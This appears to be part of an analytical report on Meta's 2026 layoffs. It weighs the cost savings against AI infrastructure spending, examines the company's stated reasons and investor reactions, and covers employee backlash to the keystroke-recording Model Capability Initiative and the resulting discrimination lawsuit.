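The layoffs offset more of the AI spending's effect on profit than the 2.9% suggests, but only briefly. Depreciation was $4.1 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase as large as the layoffs' savings would be over a full year. Most of the equipment Meta bought in 2026 has not yet added a full year's depreciation.

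The cash saving is also less certain than the $4.0 billion, because about half of that is stock. Meta doesn't pay cash for the shares it issues to employees, but when they vest, it withholds some and pays the employees' tax bill in cash, which cost it $18.4 billion in 2025. On the same assumptions, the yearly cash saving is between $1.9 billion, counting only the $240,000 part, and $3.8 billion, including the tax payments.

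#### Spending on the people who stayed

Meta's spending on people was also rising, although Zuckerberg's account of two competing costs suggests that the company was moving money from people to computers. Stock-based pay came to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, $4.7 billion more than a year earlier. That increase alone exceeds the estimated yearly saving from the layoffs.

Li attributed the growth in pay, excluding severance, to technical employees hired over the past year, "particularly AI talent". Part of what Meta saved by laying off 8,000 people therefore offset the cost of a much smaller number of expensive specialists. The "other investments" in Gale's memo could include these specialists as well as data centers.

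Meta also did not lower its forecast for total expenses after announcing the layoffs. In January, it expected to spend between $162 billion and $169 billion in 2026, and it kept that range in April. Either it had already allowed for the layoffs in January, when executives were planning Project OT, or it expected other costs to use up the savings.

### Why Meta made the cuts

#### Paying for AI

Meta's own statements support this explanation best. Gale, Li and Zuckerberg all gave it to employees and investors within eight days. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* (2026) called the April announcement an explicit statement that Meta was trading headcount for computing power. That description fits what Zuckerberg said a week later better than it fits Gale's memo.

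The small saving suggests that cutting costs doesn't fully explain the cuts, but it could still have been a motive. Executives under pressure over rising costs may seek even small savings. Meta had also told investors that operating income would grow in 2026, and employees' pay reduces operating income immediately.

But if money had been the only reason for the layoffs, Meta would have had a stronger case for a second round in November than for the one in May. By October, its free cash flow was negative and it had raised its capital expenditure forecast twice more, yet it did not go ahead with the second round.

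#### Expecting AI to do the work

Zuckerberg rejected this explanation at the meeting on 30 April. According to Paul, Zuckerberg said the cuts were unrelated to Meta's new "AI native" team structure and its efforts to build agents. He said that getting employees to use AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", but added that "we'll see how all this stuff trends".

That claim is hard to defend, because the cuts and the new team structure were both part of Project OT. Two days before the layoffs, Gale also wrote in a memo that the new structure of smaller teams would "make us more productive" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts*, 2026).

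Zuckerberg's remark about AI tools is easier to believe. Meta was planning around productivity gains it expected to make. The gains it had already made were modest compared with what the plan required, and they may not have been the reason for the job cuts. If they weren't, his denial was accurate about April 2026 but misleading about the plan as a whole.

Zuckerberg also spoke differently to investors. On 29 April, the day before the staff meeting, he told them that one or two people were now building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, and that Meta was "streamlining" its teams. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) suggests that the gains were still too small to affect staffing, that he was choosing his words more carefully for employees, or both.

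On the same call, Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li how much of the 10% cut came from AI efficiencies and how much from "the need to stay fit". Li did not give a breakdown. She said Meta preferred to use AI tools to build more products than before, was investing heavily in infrastructure, and did not know what its best size would be in the future.

#### Trimming earlier over-hiring

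Meta attributed its 2022 layoffs to over-hiring during the pandemic, but it did not give that reason in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the May cuts as structural and not based on performance, although Project OT also included pushing out people Meta considered poor performers.

There is little evidence in these figures that Meta over-hired across the whole company. Headcount grew 6% in 2025 while revenue grew 22%. Until the spring, Meta also planned to fill the 6,000 vacancies it then closed, which suggests it did not think it had too many people. It may still have had too many managers or too many people on particular teams. Zuckerberg told investors he didn't want teams to be "bigger than they need to be", but he did not say whether he meant teams that had hired badly or teams that needed fewer people because their tools had improved.

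#### The charge of "AI-washing"

Critics of technology layoffs use the term "AI-washing" when companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that says AI now does the work looks advanced and avoids admitting that it hired too many people or misjudged demand, which would make it look badly run.

The charge fits Meta better as a claim that it used AI spending to justify ordinary cost-cutting. The usual version does not fit what Meta told its staff, because Zuckerberg denied that AI was replacing their work. The claim about spending has some force because the $4.0 billion saving covers about 3% of the $140 billion investment. The investment therefore doesn't explain why Meta chose these cuts over other ways of raising the money.

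Still, Meta really was spending the money, and its plan to have agents take over work was already three months old when Gale wrote her memo. The better criticism is that Meta told employees about the cost of AI but played down how much it was counting on AI to do their jobs, which is almost the reverse of AI-washing.

The two AI explanations are also compatible. The expected gains gave executives a reason to think Meta could manage with fewer people, and the cost of computing gave them a reason to lay off some employees instead of reassigning them all. Meta has published nothing that shows how much each reason mattered.

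### How investors responded

Meta's shares fell 9% in after-hours trading on 29 April, according to The Next Web, even though revenue had grown 33%. *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026) says investors "flinched" at the spending. Meta had announced the layoffs six days earlier, but the promise of a smaller payroll did not prevent the fall. This is unsurprising, since Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion that day, two and a half times what the layoffs would save in a year.

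On the call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what signs Zuckerberg was watching to make sure the investment would earn a healthy return. Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". He said Meta would build good models and products, get them to billions of people, and then make money from them, but did not have a very precise plan for how each product would grow. That sequence had worked for Instagram and WhatsApp, though neither had needed anything close to $140 billion in a year.

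The October results had the opposite effect on Meta's shares, which rose more than 5% after hours, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. By most measures of spending, the results were worse. Meta raised the bottom of its forecast by another $5 billion and reported negative free cash flow. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge had also ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, a ruling it plans to appeal. But revenue had beaten analysts' expectations by more than $1 billion, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) linked the rise in the shares to revenue growth.

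On both days, investors appear to have cared mainly about whether AI spending would increase revenue, and much less about the layoffs. By October, analysts had already raised their forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to about $140 billion, over $14 billion more than in April, so Meta's new range was unlikely to surprise them. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whose research Gerut cites, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

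## How employees and outside observers reacted

The same week it announced the May layoffs, Meta told its US employees that it would start recording how they used their computers so that AI agents could learn from them. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), probably did more than any other measure to convince staff that they were training their replacements.

### The Model Capability Initiative

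A Meta AI researcher described MCI in an internal post on 21 April, two days before Janelle Gale's layoff memo. The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots, according to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. The researcher wrote that all employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

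An agent that operates a computer repeatedly receives an image of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking on a certain point, and receives a new image showing the result. To learn this from people, a model needs many examples that pair a screen with what somebody did next. Suppose an employee filing an expense claim picks the wrong cost center from a dropdown menu, notices and goes back to change it. A recording would include the clicks, the mistake and the correction, but written instructions would only include "choose a cost center".

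Such recordings are scarce. Alexandr Wang told an interviewer in 2024, before he joined Meta, that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the remark and describes MCI as one attempt to solve the problem.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone defended the program on the same grounds, saying Meta's models needed "real examples" of people using computers. He said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. He also said Meta had safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not specify what it would leave out.

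Meta needed the data, but that doesn't explain why it had to record employees across the United States without their consent. It could have paid volunteers to carry out set tasks. But their recordings would probably have covered less of the ordinary working day, and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wanted agents to learn from the moments when a person had to correct them.

Employees raised objections with Bosworth on Meta's internal forums, and Platformer obtained screenshots of his answers. One person asked about personal information in Gmail, which the software could observe. Bosworth replied that anyone concerned might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. When asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, he answered, "the usual kind?" He wrote to an employee who wanted to opt out, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta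 did not run the program in Europe, where privacy and labor laws prevent this sort of tracking.

#### The fear of replacement

Bosworth had described the purpose of Meta's data collection in a memo on 20 April. He wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while employees would "direct, review and help them improve". Gale announced the layoffs three days later.

Platformer compared MCI to Taylorism, the early 20th-century practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardize skilled work and give it to lower-paid workers. Stone's assurances did not address this concern, because an agent trained on thousands of people's clicks could threaten their jobs even if Meta never used the clicks to rate anyone.

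In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* (2026), Gergely Orosz argues that the later revelations about Project OT proved the employees right. He reads Meta's AI initiatives as a way to lay off as many people as possible without losing productivity. The planning documents support the fear that AI would take over much of the daily work, but "as many as possible" goes too far, because Meta also planned to move people into other roles. MCI was meant to teach skills such as using menus and keyboard shortcuts, which an agent needs for almost any office work but which are only a small part of an engineer's job.

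### How Meta retreated

Meta changed the terms of MCI several times in its first three months.

| Date in 2026 | Terms for US employees |
|---|---|
| 21 April | Recording on work laptops, with no opt-out |
| Early June | Pauses of up to 30 minutes, and exemptions on request |
| About 22 June | Recording suspended |
| 2 July | Any restart to be voluntary |
| Mid-September | Recording still suspended |

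Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that the BBC saw the memo introducing the pauses and exemptions. The exemptions may have been the larger concession, but in *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

Pausing the recording helped only people who could predict when something sensitive would appear. An employee could pause it before filling in an immigration form, but not before a colleague sent an unexpected message about an illness. The colleague had no control over the recording on the recipient's laptop. Opponents found the changes inadequate and called on Zuckerberg to scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports.

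Meta suspended the program less than three weeks later, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data the program had collected, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) and *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) both attribute the pause to this exposure. Employees had warned about passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, but no report establishes how many people opened the exposed data or what they saw.

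The exposure explains the suspension better than the protests do, because Meta had kept recording through weeks of protest. But the protests probably contributed to the decision of 2 July, when Bosworth reversed his answer from April and told staff that any restart would be "opt-in". Meta could instead have fixed the access settings and gone back to recording everyone. The opt-in decision also suggests that Meta thought it could manage with volunteers.

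At the same meeting, Bosworth said a review of the incident had indicated that no employee data went into AI training, Paul and Rozen reported. He may have meant only the exposed data, but if he meant everything MCI had collected, Meta had not trained its models on any of the two months of recordings, and employees had not yet trained their replacements in this way. Business Standard, citing *Business Insider*, wrote in September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained a model on any of it. Meta was still describing the program as suspended rather than canceled at that time, and no report of a restart had appeared by early December.

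### The petition and the survey

Employees started a petition against MCI soon after Meta announced it. The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by 3 June, according to Toohey. Later that month it had about 1,600, according to Landes's *Meta Employee Hijacks AI Livestream, Unleashes Profanity-Laced Tirade On Top Execs*. Business Standard gives the highest count, more than 1,800.

That is about 2.3% of the 77,986 people Meta employed at the end of March. The share among those affected was higher because MCI covered only the United States, but Meta does not publish a US headcount. Some employees who agreed with the petition may also have been reluctant to sign it while Meta was deciding whom to lay off.

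Meta's Pulse survey is a better guide to opinion across the company. Favorable sentiment fell from 74% to 55% in its half-year results, The Next Web reports, citing Reuters' investigation. Among the roughly 67,500 people who remained after the layoffs, a drop of 19 percentage points would equal about 12,800 employees, seven times as many as signed the petition. That assumes respondents were typical of the staff, and Meta has not published the response rate.

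The layoffs could have lowered the result by removing satisfied people, but only slightly. If 74 of 100 employees had been favorable and Meta had laid off ten of those 74, 64 of the remaining 90, or 71%, would still have been favorable. Nearly all of the drop must have come from people who stayed and changed their minds, or from other changes in who answered.

A majority still gave favorable answers, which the leaked posts would not have suggested. People who leak messages or speak anonymously to reporters are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, so their accounts show what the complaints were but not how many people shared them. The 45% who did not answer favorably may include some who were neutral. The survey cannot separate the effect of MCI from that of the layoffs and transfers.

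Remarks by two executives, who have little reason to exaggerate their own staff's unhappiness, fit the survey. Chief product officer Chris Cox described the atmosphere inside Meta as "brutal", Dunham reports. According to the Dallas Express, Bosworth called morale close to the worst in 20 years, a period that includes the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

### Protest, organizing and resignations

The most public outburst came in the week of Zuckerberg's memo, when an employee disrupted a livestreamed company-wide meeting that thousands of colleagues were watching, according to Stephens (2026), in *Livestream meltdown exposes growing unrest over Meta's AI strategy*. Landes reports that the employee took over the audio during a presentation on AI and insulted an executive. One employee's outburst is weak evidence of what others thought, and no report establishes that Zuckerberg was responding to it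 when he wrote to staff that Friday.

In a quieter protest, employees answered executives' internal posts with pictures of elephants, The Next Web reports. The pictures presumably referred to the elephant in the room. According to TechSpot, Meta's leaders had largely avoided discussing reports of deeper cuts with ordinary staff in the spring.

Both outlets also write that labor organizing gained ground, but neither names a union or gives a number of members, so its scale is unclear. Organizing among tech workers often starts with a shared grievance, and MCI gave one to employees in every US office.

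In August, Orosz described resignations among software engineers in *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* and blamed Meta's treatment of them. Apart from the May layoffs, Meta's headcount fell by only about 700 over the summer, which fits a serious loss in certain engineering teams better than a mass departure from the company.

### The lawsuit over the layoffs

The 26 employees who sued Meta on 13 July combined the complaints about tracking and layoffs. They allege that Meta's productivity score drew on keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). They also list an internal AI assistant called Metamate and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own documents and messages. They say dashboards counted tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, as a rough measure of each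 person's AI use.

Suppose Meta counted the AI tokens each employee used over 26 weeks, and one employee was on medical leave for 13 of those weeks. If that employee used AI as much as their colleagues while at work, their total would be half as large. A manager who saw only the total could mistake the leave for a lack of effort. The plaintiffs allege that their leave counted against them in this way, and they have brought 21 claims under federal and state laws on leave, disability, pregnancy and discrimination.

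If Meta had used MCI data in such a score, it would have broken the promise Stone made in April. But MCI started only about four weeks before the layoffs, so it could have added little to a measure of several months of work. The claim depends more on whether Meta was already collecting similar data by other means.

#### Meta's answer

In a sworn statement submitted by Meta, human-resources director Linh Doan said business leaders had chosen who would lose their jobs by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She said AI had made none of the decisions, and that no plaintiff lost their job because of leave, disability or any other protected characteristic.

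Of the criteria Doan listed, past performance ratings matter most to the dispute. The plaintiffs say their reviews depended partly on how much they had adopted AI, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. If so, a manager could have used only Doan's criteria and still penalized someone for being on leave. Meta also denied considering AI usage when it chose people for layoffs or reviewed their performance, as Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*.

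#### The judge's rulings

The plaintiffs asked for an emergency order to keep their jobs while they pursued their claims in private arbitration. US District Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July, five days before Meta could start ending their employment. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but did not find that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He also held that an arbitrator could later compensate them for lost pay, health insurance and stock.

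Orrick was less sure about four plaintiffs who held work visas sponsored by Meta. They had up to 60 days after their jobs ended to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country, and money might not make up for having to leave. He called that harm "more than speculation" and asked for more information.

The plaintiffs' biggest problem was a lack of evidence. Orrick wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened", and without evidence to rebut Meta's account he had to accept it for the time being, so his refusal is not a finding that the account is true. The plaintiffs' lawyers publicly asked current and former employees to share what they knew about how Meta had chosen people.

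At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win even a longer-lasting temporary order, Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. He thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where the plaintiffs could seek an independent audit of Meta's decisions. No report of his final ruling had appeared by early December.

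The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes in arbitration, which kept them from bringing a class action or going before a jury. They could sue only because the agreements made an exception for urgent court orders. Arbitration is confidential, so even an audit that went against Meta might stay private. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory could not share the proof with other employees. The suit appears to be the first of its kind against a major US company, but outsiders may never learn how Meta chose the 8,000.

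### Responses to the June memo

#### Employees

The hackathon drew the most detailed replies. IBTimes UK, citing *Wired*, quotes an employee who was "literally preoccupied with keeping the lights on" and had no time or incentive to take part. A second doubted that Meta still supported a hackathon culture, because it was asking people "to cover more work with less support" while laying off their colleagues. A third had joined earlier hackathons but could not see how to fit one around "pod sprints", the short work cycles of the new small teams. Meta did not dispute that the messages were real.

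These three messages, from a workforce of tens of thousands, are too few to show how many people disliked the idea. But the complaint about workload fits other evidence, including the teams that had lost 30–40% of their people. Zuckerberg had offered the event partly to lift morale, but it was another demand on employees who were already short of time.

Employees also doubted his statement that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, as Paul and Rozen noted again in July. In April, Platformer had heard rumors from staff that much bigger cuts were coming. Meta did have a larger plan, as some had suspected, but Zuckerberg had already called off the November layoffs.

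#### Commentators

Writers outside Meta were generally kinder to the memo than the employees quoted. Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*, called it "a rare mea culpa. Sort of." He thought Zuckerberg was trying to make amends but might also have been preparing staff for more disruption as AI spending rose. Zuckerberg's prediction that Meta would make further mistakes supports the idea that he was preparing staff. Small also used the word "apology", which is harder to support because none of the passages Reuters quoted contains one.

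Dunham, writing for human-resources managers, thought Zuckerberg was candid about the limits of what he could foresee. His best example, the "crystal ball" remark, comes from April rather than the June memo. Both times, Zuckerberg admitted that he didn't know the future, but he was much less open about plans he knew Meta had already made.

Dunham also said that Meta had moved faster than its workforce planning and communication could handle, and that companies should plan continuously for AI adoption instead of treating it as a single restructuring. Zuckerberg partly agreed in July, when he conceded that executives had misjudged the timing. The badly sized teams and the managers with 50 reports are consistent with Dunham's criticism.

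Poor communication is a weaker explanation for the reaction to MCI. Bosworth had told employees plainly that agents would do most of the work and that nobody could opt out. They understood him and objected to the program itself, so better communication would not have solved the problem. The promise to make any future recording voluntary did address their objection.

Meta's public message was more hopeful. By the summer, the company was advertising that it was "betting on people". In July, Tech Brew contrasted that slogan with the layoffs, transfers, tracking and lawsuit.
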